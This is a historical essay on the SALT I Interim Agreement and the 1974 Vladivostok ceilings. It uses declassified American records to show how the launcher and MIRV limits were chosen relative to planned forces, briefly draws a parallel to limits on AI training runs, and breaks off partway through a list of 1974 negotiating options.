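# Nuclear arms ceilings set at or above planned force levels: SALT I, Vladivostok and the lessons for AI

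## What the 1972 and 1974 agreements limited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over their long-range nuclear weapons. The first round ran from November 1969 to May 1972 and ended with an agreement that froze each side's missile launchers at roughly the number it had already built or begun. In November 1974, near Vladivostok on the Soviet Pacific coast, the two leaders settled on equal ceilings for a longer-lasting agreement, limiting each side to 2,400 launchers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with several warheads. Critics said these limits ratified build-ups that both governments intended anyway, while defenders said they stopped larger ones. Limits on AI training set above the training runs developers already plan now raise the same question of whether they would prevent larger ones.

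### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

Each country could strike the other in three ways. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land, usually from an underground silo. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber carries bombs or missiles. The negotiators counted launchers, meaning the silos, tubes and aircraft.

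The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Soviet Union was still building fast around 1970. Its ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, and its submarine launchers quadrupled. The United States kept a lead in long-range bombers.

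The United States and the Soviet Union were adding warheads. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads carried by a single missile, each aimed at its own target. A country that replaces a one-warhead missile with one that carries three can hit three targets instead of one without adding a launcher.

The number of warheads a missile can carry depends on its throw-weight, which is roughly its payload. The SALT II *Treaty* (1979; FAS copy) later formally defined throw-weight as the weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any decoys or other aids to getting past defences. Soviet missiles generally had more throw-weight than American ones. *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (Seik, 1973) reprinted for NATO the March 1973 Senate testimony of Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs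 of Staff. Moorer had no conclusive evidence yet of a working Soviet MIRV, but he warned that once the Soviet Union had one, its larger missiles would let it narrow the American lead in warheads considerably without breaking the 1972 agreement.

The agreements limited launchers, even though warheads do the damage, mostly because launchers were what each side could see. In *The Faces of Verification*, Robert Perry (1977), of the Rand Corporation, recounts that in 1970 the Soviet Union refused to consider on-site inspection any further for these agreements. That left satellites and other remote sensors, which the diplomats called "national technical means". Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in a 1972 speech quoted in The Space Review that the photo-reconnaissance satellite was "the primary means of verification for SALT". Satellites could see the large construction site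 of a silo or a missile submarine being built in a known shipyard, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Perry called the ability of satellites to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent".

Verification was probably not the only reason for counting launchers, since doing so also left MIRVs, in which the United States was ahead, unrestricted. The 1979 treaty partly got around the verification problem by counting every launcher of a given type as MIRVed, whatever was inside it, once either side had tested that type with a MIRVed missile.

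### The Interim Agreement of 1972

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each side's defences against ballistic missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each. FAS's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) has eight short articles and a protocol, followed by a longer set of agreed and unilateral statements.

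Article I barred both sides from starting any additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish silos already under active construction when the agreement was signed. The article did not cover mobile ICBMs. The American delegation had wanted to ban them too, but dropped the demand six days before the signing. It instead declared that the United States would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet side did not sign this statement.

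Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The Americans had in mind the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. The two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant, so the United States had to rely on its own definition.

Article III limited submarine launchers, and the modern submarines that carried them, to the numbers operational and under construction on the day of signature. The protocol let each side add SLBM launchers above its starting level if it dismantled an equal number of older ones, either ICBM launchers of pre-1964 types or launchers on older submarines. Dismantling had to begin by the time the replacement submarine started sea trials.

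Article IV permitted modernization and replacement within these numbers. The main physical restraint was on silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. In its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) noted that the United States could keep fitting its silos for the Minuteman III and its submarines for the Poseidon, the two American missiles with MIRVs.

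The remaining articles forbade interference with the other side's satellites and deliberate concealment from them, assigned compliance questions to a joint commission, and committed both governments to keep negotiating. The agreement took effect on 3 October 1972 for five years, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, each government announced shortly before the agreement was due to expire that it would keep observing the limits while talks on a successor continued.

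SALT I did not limit bombers or warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that both sides could therefore expand their forces by adding either.

### The 1972 numbers

The submarine figures below come from the protocol. Neither the agreement nor the protocol contains an ICBM total, because Article I only stopped new construction. The ICBM figures come from the Department of State's letter, and the Soviet figure, "about 1,618", was an American estimate. The counts of older missiles come from Moorer's testimony.

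| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, operational or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| **Total before replacement** | **1,710** | **2,358** |
| Older ICBM launchers available to trade in | 54 (Titan II) | 209 (SS-7 and SS-8) |
| ICBM launchers after trading in all of them | 1,000 | 1,409 |
| Maximum SLBM launchers | 710 | 950 |
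| **Total after full replacement** | **1,710** | **2,359** |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Replacing 54 Titan ICBMs with submarine launchers would cut the American ICBM force from 1,054 to 1,000 and raise the submarine force from 656 to 710, leaving the total at 1,710. Replacing 209 old Soviet ICBMs in the same way would raise the Soviet submarine force from 740 to 949, one short of the permitted 950. The gap comes from rounding, as Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, explained in a *Backchannel Message* (1972) to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser: 950 minus 209 gave 741, "rounded to 740".

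The rise from 740 to 950 therefore replaced old land missiles with new submarine ones, which improved the force but added no launchers to the total. Accounts that list 1,618 ICBMs and 950 SLBMs side by side as the Soviet limits can lead readers to add them up to 2,568, a total the agreement never allowed.

Outright errors are also common. The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, gives the American submarine limit as 744, but the protocol sets it at 710. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* wrongly gives the Soviet total as 2,348.

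### The Vladivostok framework of 1974

President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev on 23 and 24 November 1974. Their public joint statement, the *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), promised each side "a certain agreed aggregate number" of launchers and another number for MIRVed missiles, but gave neither figure. The figures are in an aide-mémoire, a diplomatic note recording what the leaders had agreed, which Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador on 10 December. The note was secret, but the State Department has since published it as the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*.

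The first limit allowed each side a total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. Each side could divide the total as it liked, which negotiators called freedom to mix, but the ban on new ICBM silos stayed in place. If a bomber carried air-to-surface missiles with a range over 600 kilometres, each of those missiles counted toward the 2,400. The second limit allowed each side 1,320 ICBMs and SLBMs with MIRVs, but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

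Much of the rest of the new agreement was carried over from 1972, including the ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones, the 10 to 15 per cent limit on increases in silo dimensions, and the permission to modernize. The agreement was to run from October 1977 to 31 December 1985. Talks on further limits "and possible reductions" were to start no later than 1980–81.

Unlike the Interim Agreement, the Vladivostok terms set equal ceilings, included bombers and put a first limit on MIRVs. The aide-mémoire was a framework rather than a treaty, setting out what both sides would follow "in working out a new agreement", which they hoped to sign in 1975. They signed it in June 1979 as SALT II, with a ceiling of 2,400 that would fall to 2,250 from the start of 1981.

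### Three baselines for a ceiling

Whether a ceiling of 2,400 is high or low depends on the force one compares it with, and there are at least three candidates. Forces in being are the weapons deployed on the day of the agreement. The planned force is what a government's own approved programmes would give it by a stated date. The projected force is what the other side's intelligence services expect it to build if there is no limit. Headroom is the ceiling minus the chosen force, and a negative figure means a required cut.

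Suppose a country has 900 launchers deployed. Its approved programmes will take it to 1,300 in five years, but its rival's intelligence service expects it to reach 1,700. The two countries agree on a ceiling of 1,300.

| Baseline | Launchers | Headroom under a ceiling of 1,300 | What the ceiling looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces in being | 900 | +400 | a licence to build |
| Planned force | 1,300 | 0 | a freeze on the existing plan |
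| Projected force | 1,700 | −400 | a cut |

A critic can say that this deal allowed 400 more launchers and a defender can say that it prevented 400, and both figures are arithmetically correct.

A ceiling binds if the country ends up with fewer launchers than it would have had without the ceiling. None of the three baselines is exactly the number it would have had. The planned force usually comes closest, because the government has approved it and at least begun to pay for it, but governments cancel programmes and start new ones. A projection is an outsider's guess, and a cautious outsider may prefer to guess high.

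The 1972 limit on Soviet submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launchers looks very different depending on whether it is compared with existing or projected forces. An American intelligence estimate on The Black Vault, a site that collects declassified documents, put the Soviet Union at 516 operational SLBM launchers on 1 October 1972. The ceiling of 950 allowed 434 more, though some of these were available only through trade-ins. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), White House briefing notes from the month of the signing, instead compared the ceiling with a projection. At eight or nine new submarines a year, the Soviet Union could have had more than 1,000 launchers within five years, and on that view the ceiling required at least 50 fewer launchers than projected.

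Washington did not know what force levels the Soviet government planned. In *The strategic balance*, part of his February 1971 foreign policy report, Nixon noted that the Soviet Union seemed to have slowed its deployment of land-based launchers in recent months. He could not say why. Its leaders might have decided that they had enough, or they might have been pausing before introducing a better missile. According to the 1972 briefing notes, the Soviets might never have meant to exceed their existing number of ICBMs, but now they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement.

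In the autumn of 1972, American officials preparing for the next round of talks had to choose a baseline. According to the OSD Historical Office, they considered setting the same total for both countries at the current American level of 2,200, the current Soviet level of 2,500, or about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate, but the United States would benefit from the extra room only if Congress paid for a build-up, and he wasn't sure it would. The eventual ceiling of 2,400 let the United States add 200 to its 1972 level and required the Soviet Union to cut 100 from its own.

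The Vladivostok limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles also looks looser in a comparison that stops in 1976 than in one that runs to 1985. Moorer expected the United States to have 550 Minuteman IIIs by the middle of 1975 and 31 Poseidon submarines, with 16 tubes each, by the middle of 1976. That makes 1,046 MIRVed missiles, 274 below the limit. But the limit was meant to last until the end of 1985, and the first submarine of the new Trident class, with MIRVed missiles of its own, was due in late 1978.

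Headroom also depends on the unit being counted. In 1972 the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and was allowed 1,054, so it had no room to add more. It could still add warheads, up to the number its missiles could carry.

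## Declassified records of SALT I: how the freeze levels were chosen

The American government deliberately left itself room to add warheads. Between 1969 and 1972 its officials drafted several proposals that would have removed that room, but Nixon either withheld them from the negotiations or attached a condition that the Soviet Union had resisted for years. The minutes, telegrams and telephone transcripts, now public, show what each proposal would have stopped and who objected.

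### "Stop Where We Are"

In May 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both countries halt their build-ups at once. In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) traces this plan, called "Stop Where We Are", through the White House files. It would have barred both sides from deploying more missiles, bombers or anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) and from flight-testing new types. This would have ruled out MIRVs and mobile ICBMs but allowed laboratory research to continue.

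The plan would have curtailed weapons programmes under way in both countries. The Soviet Union was building up its ICBM force. The United States had flight-tested a MIRVed ICBM seven times by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more tests for the next twelve months. It justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and Smith argued that this justification would disappear if the Soviet Union stopped building them.

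His agency also thought the United States would be safer. It predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit each SS-9 missile with up to eight warheads, so that 400 missiles could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the 1,000 Minuteman silos. Officials debated the plan that June in the Review Group, a committee of the main agencies, which Kissinger chaired. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, the agency calculated that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the plan. Smith said that 44 per cent would survive if there were no agreement. Kissinger agreed that the plan would favour the United States, and thought this might be an obstacle to Soviet consent.

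Major General Royal Allison spoke against it for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said that a ban on MIRVs or MIRV testing meant controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. He doubted that the two sides could define bombers well enough to limit them, since a country could fit new missiles to an old aircraft. He also said that some military experts lacked confidence in the new means of verification, and that nobody had found a good answer to the Soviet lead in throw-weight.

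Smith replied that controlling technology was the whole business of arms control, and that without such control the arms race could continue and even become more expensive. He wanted the government to decide whether it was willing to limit as much as it could verify. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Kissinger's staff, said it might not be, since there could be weapons the United States would prefer to keep unlimited even if it could verify a limit perfectly.

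Laurence Lynn, also on Kissinger's staff, raised what was probably the best technical objection. If an agreement banned nearly all activity, any unexplained Soviet test would cause alarm, because Washington could not respond with a programme of its own without breaking the agreement too. R. Jack Smith of the CIA made a compatible point in favour of a broad ban, which he thought would be easier to verify because any new test or deployment would be suspicious.

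By then Nixon had dismissed the plan. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from mid-June 1969, he calls it "a gimmick" that was useful as propaganda but that neither side would negotiate on. But he asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether stopping MIRV tests for a year would bother him. Wheeler said it would, because the tests so far were not good enough and the United States would be stuck with single warheads. When Nixon asked why MIRVs mattered, Wheeler said they could hit more targets.

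The opposition was less solid than this suggests. Kieninger found that Sonnenfeldt and Lynn came to favour Smith's plan, and that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird accepted in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest but turned against one in September. Nixon did not change his mind, and on 21 July he told Smith to explore Soviet intentions in the opening talks without presenting the full range of arrangements Washington might consider. He also forbade Smith to submit "Stop Where We Are".

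### The warning about permitted channels

On 17 July 1969, four days before Nixon's letter, the Review Group compared five possible opening positions, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. The fourth added a MIRV ban to the limits in the third, and the fifth added restrictions on other missile improvements. The State Department and Smith's agency preferred the fourth and fifth, which the Joint Chiefs would not accept under any conditions.

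Kissinger asked why anyone would choose a comprehensive agreement over a limited one. Smith answered that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and that the government might then fool itself into thinking it had accomplished something. (Kieninger, who took his title from the remark, places it in June in his main text, but according to the minutes Smith made it in July.) Smith also thought that even a narrow agreement would give Moscow valuable recognition as an equal, and that the United States should get more in return than a freeze on ICBMs.

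Later in the meeting, he cited the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except those underground as a precedent. He said it had not reduced testing, and that some observers thought the United States was testing more than before. Kissinger summed up the argument accurately before the meeting ended. The White House had therefore heard the main criticism of the 1972 agreement almost three years before signing it.

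### The MIRV ban offered in April 1970

Before preliminary talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, Smith told Kissinger that a halt to MIRV testing was the only thing the Soviets might consider a fair exchange for stopping their missile build-up. Nixon had told Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Nixon did not let the US delegation raise them, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

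The United States held on to MIRVs partly because of plans made under the previous administration. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Defense Department's man on the delegation, quotes him telling Nixon on 10 November that when officials had talked of freezing the Minuteman force at 1,000, "we had planned to MIRV that force". Because the plan was to add warheads to a fixed number of launchers, a limit on launchers alone would leave it intact, but a MIRV ban would remove half of it. Nitze warned that giving up MIRVs might leave the Soviet Union with as much as a three-to-one advantage in throw-weight.

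In March 1970 Nixon ordered four detailed options for the first full round of talks. Three of them permitted MIRVs, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. In a memorandum of 13 March, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (National Security Archive), Ronald Spiers of the State Department argued that a MIRV ban and very low ABM levels would serve American security best, but he advised the delegation to pursue launcher limits in the meantime to curb the SS-9 build-up as soon as possible.

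Congress was pressing for a MIRV ban, and in April the delegation offered one in Vienna. The Soviet delegation answered with a different one.

| | American offer | Soviet counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | none |

Each offer suited the side that made it. The United States was a few months from finishing its tests. Under its own offer, it could have kept producing and storing MIRVs, while the Soviet Union, which had not yet tested one, could not have developed any. Under the Soviet offer, the United States would have had to stop production, while Soviet engineers could have kept testing until they caught up. Satellites could not verify a ban on production, so the United States would have had to trust the Soviet Union to comply.

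Kieninger argues that Kissinger added on-site inspection to make sure Moscow would refuse. There was an honest case for inspection. At the July 1969 meeting, the CIA's representative said everyone agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on MIRV deployment by itself. But Kissinger wondered at the same meeting whether a ban on flight tests required inspection at all. John McCloy's General Advisory Committee, a panel of outsiders that advised the president on arms control, thought it did not.

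A committee document at the National Security Archive also suggested combining the two offers by adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal, which the Soviet delegation renewed in Helsinki on 13 November. The combined ban would have covered tests, production and deployment, and American intelligence could have monitored the tests. The committee pointed out that the United States had never proposed a flight-test ban without on-site inspection. In June 1969 Nixon had said that his negotiators should raise inspection and get something in return for dropping it. They never offered to drop it in exchange for a MIRV ban. This supports Kieninger's reading, though he infers the motive and does not quote Kissinger stating it.

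Along with the MIRV offer, the Americans proposed that both sides freeze ICBM and SLBM launchers at 1,710, the existing American total, and then remove 100 a year for seven years, leaving 1,010. The freeze alone would not have required the United States to give up any launchers. The reductions would have eliminated 700 American launchers, but the reductions option in Nixon's March directive permitted MIRVs, and 1,010 missiles with two warheads each carry more warheads than 1,710 missiles with one each.

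The proposal would have severely limited the Soviet Union, whose total in May 1972 was 648 launchers above the proposed freeze. Llewellyn Thompson, a member of the delegation and former ambassador to Moscow, had told Nixon days earlier that the Soviets could never agree to scrap so many newly built weapons. Moscow rejected the proposal, which also left out American aircraft based in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory.

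Nitze favoured a still deeper cut, to 500 ICBM launchers on each side, with a limit on the size of each missile. That would have eliminated more than half of the American ICBM force and about two-thirds of the force the Soviet Union had built or begun by 1972. But Nitze did not control American policy, and Kissinger settled the main terms in private with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

### The retreat to launchers alone

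McCloy wrote to Nixon on 27 June 1970 that the inspection demand left the government open to the charge that its offer was unreasonable. He warned that Washington was heading for an agreement that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". He also doubted that anyone could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it was separated from the other limits. The United States finished its MIRV tests that summer. A ban on testing alone would now have preserved an American lead, and in Kieninger's view Moscow could no longer accept one unless it also covered production and deployment.

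Moscow wanted to limit defences first, and in December 1970 it formally proposed an ABM agreement that left offensive weapons for later. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* notes that this would have let the Soviet Union continue its missile programme. Some American officials were willing to accept because they thought neither side would need as many missiles if the other had few defences. Kissinger had refused a similar proposal that summer because he thought accepting it would mean giving up his means of restraining the Soviet build-up.

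Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise, which Nixon announced on 20 May 1971. The two governments would conclude an ABM agreement along with some limits on offensive weapons. Eight days before the announcement, McCloy had warned Nixon that simple ceilings on ICBMs and SLBMs would permit a new competition in MIRVs. When Smith tried in July to revive a complete ABM ban, Nixon replied that he was reluctant to move the talks back towards comprehensive agreements. In August he told Laird and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

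Nitze and McCloy disliked the result for almost opposite reasons. McCloy feared an American and Soviet race in MIRVs, while Nitze feared that Congress would stop paying for new American weapons once an interim agreement was in force, leaving Washington with little to trade for cuts in the large Soviet missiles. Both expected the public to think the agreement had restrained more than it had.

### How 62 submarines and 950 tubes became the limit

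The last major issue was whether to include submarines. On 6 April 1972 Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow had studied this and found it "very difficult". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these exchanges, Dobrynin suggested settling ICBMs and ABMs first and putting submarines at the top of the agenda for the next round. Kissinger replied that the United States was already accepting fewer land-based missiles, and that leaving out submarines would require compensation elsewhere, perhaps a small American advantage in ABMs.

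The Americans had concessions to offer in return for including submarines in the freeze. They had been asking for two ABM sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union, and Smith was ready to propose two each if Moscow gave way on submarines. Kissinger had also suggested to Dobrynin that the Soviet navy could replace missiles on its old submarines with missiles on new ones. Brezhnev wanted the offensive freeze to last only three years, but Moscow eventually accepted a longer one and agreed to include submarines.

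On 25 May, the day before the signing, Kissinger explained the origin of the submarine limit to Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records his explanation. Washington believed that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern submarines. Converting the older G-class and H-class boats into modern ones would bring the fleet to 48. Trading in the SS-7 and SS-8, the oldest Soviet ICBMs, would bring it to 62.

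Kissinger gave his figures to Dobrynin, and Brezhnev later handed Kissinger a paper that listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers. "This is how the 62 originated with us," Kissinger said. The ceiling was therefore based on an American estimate of what the Soviet Union already had, with its old launchers converted into new ones, rather than on an estimate of what the Soviet navy needed or wanted.

At the summit, the two sides argued over how many new submarines the Soviet Union could finish before it had to start retiring old launchers. Nobody was disputing the ceilings of 62 modern submarines and 950 launchers by then. Smirnov wanted retirements to begin at 48 modern submarines with 16 tubes each, or 768 tubes. Kissinger did not believe that the Soviet Union had 48, and said the Senate would reject an agreement that let it build for years without retiring anything. He proposed 740 tubes, including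 those on old submarines.

They argued before and after that evening's performance of *Swan Lake*. Smirnov accepted that the 740 would include missiles on the nuclear-powered H-class submarines. Gromyko would not count the approximately 70 missiles on the diesel-powered G-class. Kissinger suggested leaving them out unless the Soviet navy fitted those boats with modern missiles, although Washington had cabled him that day that the 950 must cover missiles on every class of submarine. Under his compromise, the Soviet navy could keep about 70 old missiles in addition to the 950.

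By a rough calculation, the protocol let the Soviet Union have 22 to 54 more modern submarine tubes than Washington thought it had built or begun, enough for about one to three submarines, before it had to retire any older launchers. Kissinger put the G-class and H-class together at about 100 missiles, which leaves about 30 for the H-class. Subtracting those 30 from the starting level of 740 leaves 710 tubes for modern submarines, while the 41 to 43 boats that Washington counted would have 656 to 688. Smirnov had asked for 58 more than the 710.

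The maximum of 62 is harder to compare with Soviet plans, because the American files contain no Soviet building programme. Smirnov said that his navy thought the figures "extremely small", but he was bargaining, and he said it in reply to Kissinger's complaints about the Pentagon. Moscow's reluctance to include submarines at all suggests that it wanted to keep building them. But it adopted Kissinger's 62 and 950 without asking for more, which would be surprising if it had a firm plan for the 80 or so submarines in American projections. The most natural reading is that 62 was fairly close to what Moscow expected to have by 1977, but the evidence is thin.

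The American submarine limit allowed three more boats than the existing 41, but Washington did not intend to use the extra allowance. Smirnov referred in passing to a letter under which the United States would not use the additional three, and Kissinger did not contradict him. Smith and his experts were absent from these conversations. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* blames their absence for unresolved points in the final terms, and adds that Nixon and Kissinger afterwards backed every new weapon the Pentagon wanted in order to limit the political damage.

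### Why the freeze cost Washington little

The White House said in its briefing papers that the agreement did not affect American programmes. According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, the United States did not intend to build more land-based missiles. Even on the fastest schedule, its next submarine, the Trident, would arrive only after the freeze expired. The notes describe the agreements as "tailored to our strategic position and our force structure".

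MIRVs were the one large offensive programme under way, and the agreement did not limit them. The Minuteman III would raise the number of warheads on American ICBMs from about 1,100 to about 2,100. According to the notes, the United States could add another 1,000 by putting MIRVs on the rest of its Minuteman missiles, and 1,500 to 2,000 more on submarines if it accepted a shorter range. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 missiles permitted to the United States amounted to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 Soviet warheads. The Defense Department's official history likewise attributes the higher Soviet launcher limits to the American lead in technology.

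None of this embarrassed the administration, which justified the agreement as a way to halt a Soviet programme that was still growing. In the briefing notes, it asked critics to compare the terms with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement". By that comparison, the United States had stopped part of the Soviet programme and given up nothing it was about to build.

Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress for the State Department, doubted that the public would be persuaded. He expected most Americans to ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one". A reasonable answer is that the administration thought Congress would not pay for a race in missile defences, and that the United States could not have added missiles in large numbers before 1978 even with the money. Without the freeze, the administration would have had to watch Soviet launchers increase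 for several years.

The case for leaving out MIRVs was weaker. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement had confined the competition "to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. Smith had warned of this effect in 1969, but Kissinger presented it as a benefit. He expected the American lead in warheads to last for the agreement's whole term even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Ten months later he advised Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage, and the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer.

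### Whether Moscow would have accepted less

Kieninger calls the first months of Nixon's presidency a unique opportunity to stop the arms race. The American records establish that Nixon had the option of proposing a comprehensive freeze and decided against it, partly because he understood that it would end the MIRV programme, but not whether the Soviet Union would have agreed.

Some signs were encouraging. Sonnenfeldt reported in December 1969 that most observers thought Moscow wanted a total ABM ban, which would lead naturally to a MIRV ban. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, sounded out the Americans on an ABM ban in July 1971. Smith had heard that lower-level Soviet officials were saying a ban on MIRV tests could come quickly, though he dismissed this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat".

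But the Soviet Union had rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964, when it was behind, and in 1969 it was behind in MIRVs. Its own 1970 proposal would have let it keep testing MIRVs. McCloy, who wanted a ban, thought Moscow had resolved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 never to be inferior again and would not give up its gains lightly. A freeze in 1969 would also have stopped the Soviet ICBM force well short of the size it reached by 1972.

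The surviving evidence is lopsided. What Smirnov, Gromyko and Dobrynin said is known from these documents mostly through American officials' notes. The State Department volume on SALT I leans towards the White House, and its editor added papers from Smith's agency to correct for this. The editor treated many records from the Defense Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs as secondary, so the military case against a MIRV ban may have been stronger than the minutes suggest. Nixon's negotiators never asked the Politburo how much it would have traded for an end to the American MIRV programme, but Soviet planning papers from 1969 could show this.

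## Declassified records of Vladivostok: how 2,400 and 1,320 were chosen

The Soviet Union proposed the ceiling of 2,400 launchers, which was close to the number it intended to keep. The United States planned to have about 2,000 but eventually asked for 2,400 as well, because Congress had asked the president not to accept a lower limit than Moscow's. The other ceiling, 1,320 MIRVed missiles, was slightly above the number the United States planned to build. American minutes and notes from the autumn of 1974 show how the two governments reached these figures in ten weeks.

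### Equal limits for unequal plans

Ford had been president for five weeks when his National Security Council discussed SALT on 14 September. Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, reported that the talks had stalled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for that day. In March Brezhnev had offered to extend the 1972 launcher limits for three years, with 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Washington refused, partly because it would have had to retire older submarines to deploy its new Tridents. At the summer summit Nixon offered a shorter extension, to 1979, with 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union, but Brezhnev turned it down.

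Both sides then turned to an agreement that would last until 1985. Kissinger thought a five-year limit would either cut into current programmes or ratify "what both sides are doing anyway", whereas a ten-year limit could slow down weapons that neither side had yet deployed. But he saw a difficulty in setting the same overall limit for both countries. The United States would have to build up to reach a limit at the Soviet level, while a lower one would require the Soviet Union to make considerable cuts before the United States made any.

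He gave figures for this at the next meeting, on 7 October. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for that day list a planned American force of about 2,000 for the 1980s: 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 740 submarine missiles and 240 B-1 supersonic bombers, which were then in development. Kissinger used 2,500 as a working figure for the Soviet plan. The table compares four possible equal ceilings with these two totals.

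| Equal ceiling | American headroom over a planned 2,000 | Soviet headroom over an estimated 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | −500 |
| 2,200 | +200 | −300 |
| 2,400 | +400 | −100 |
| 2,500 | +500 | 0 |

No equal ceiling could match the forces of both countries. Raising the common ceiling by 100 lets the Soviet Union keep 100 launchers it would otherwise have to cut, but it also allows the United States another 100 launchers it has no plans to own.

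The American plan was fairly loose. Kissinger said that projections stopped at about 1980 and that there was no formal programme for the following decade. The existing force was also larger than 2,000. By his figures, the United States had about 2,160 launchers in October 1974, including some 50 old ICBMs and 200 old B-52 bombers. It would have preferred to retire these to save money, but was keeping them as bargaining chips until it had an agreement.

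Fred Ikle, Smith's successor as head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned the meeting that an agreement should not "just ratify the programs on the two sides", because that would reward the Soviet military. He suggested equal limits at a lower level. Ford was willing to accept them if Moscow agreed. Kissinger thought Moscow would make significant reductions only if the United States first stalled the talks and began a large build-up.

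### Why Washington would not take the smaller number

An obvious solution was to give each side roughly the number it planned to have. The 1972 agreement had done something like this, and Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State, a Democrat and leading critic of SALT, had set out to prevent a repeat. In September 1972 Congress added his amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The request did not specify how high the limits should be, so equal ceilings of 1,500 would have satisfied it.

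James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, treated it as a firmer rule. On 7 October he told Ford that unequal numbers would violate the amendment and have little support in Congress. He admitted that going beyond 2,000 launchers would cost more than the Pentagon expected to spend, and that Congress might not pay, but he wanted the right to the extra launchers. Ford asked what use such a right would be without a programme to exercise it. Schlesinger replied that the treaty would run for 11 years and should not hold a future government to an unequal limit. He said the United States could reach 2,600 by keeping its B-52s and Polaris submarines alongside the new weapons, at a cost of about a billion dollars a year.

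Ford was not persuaded. One compromise under discussion would have given the Soviet Union 200 more launchers and the United States 300 more MIRVed missiles, and he offered to defend it against Schlesinger on the floor of Congress. Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that another 300 MIRVed missiles would add little once a country had about 600. Kissinger replied that in that case 200 more Soviet launchers would do little harm.

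He developed the argument in a paper for the next meeting, on 18 October. In *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1974), Kissinger set out four options:

- **Equal totals:** both sides start at 2,500 launchers and fall to 2,000 by 1985, with no limit on MIRVs.
- **Equal totals and equal throw-weight:** the same totals, with limits on missile payload that would force the Soviet Union to redesign its forces.
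- **Offsetting advantages:** by 1985 the Soviet Union has 2,200 launchers to the American 2,000, but only 1,050 MIRVed missiles to the American 1,300.
- **Equal rights:** each side chooses either 2,000 launchers with 1,300 MIRVed missiles or 2,200 launchers with 1,050.

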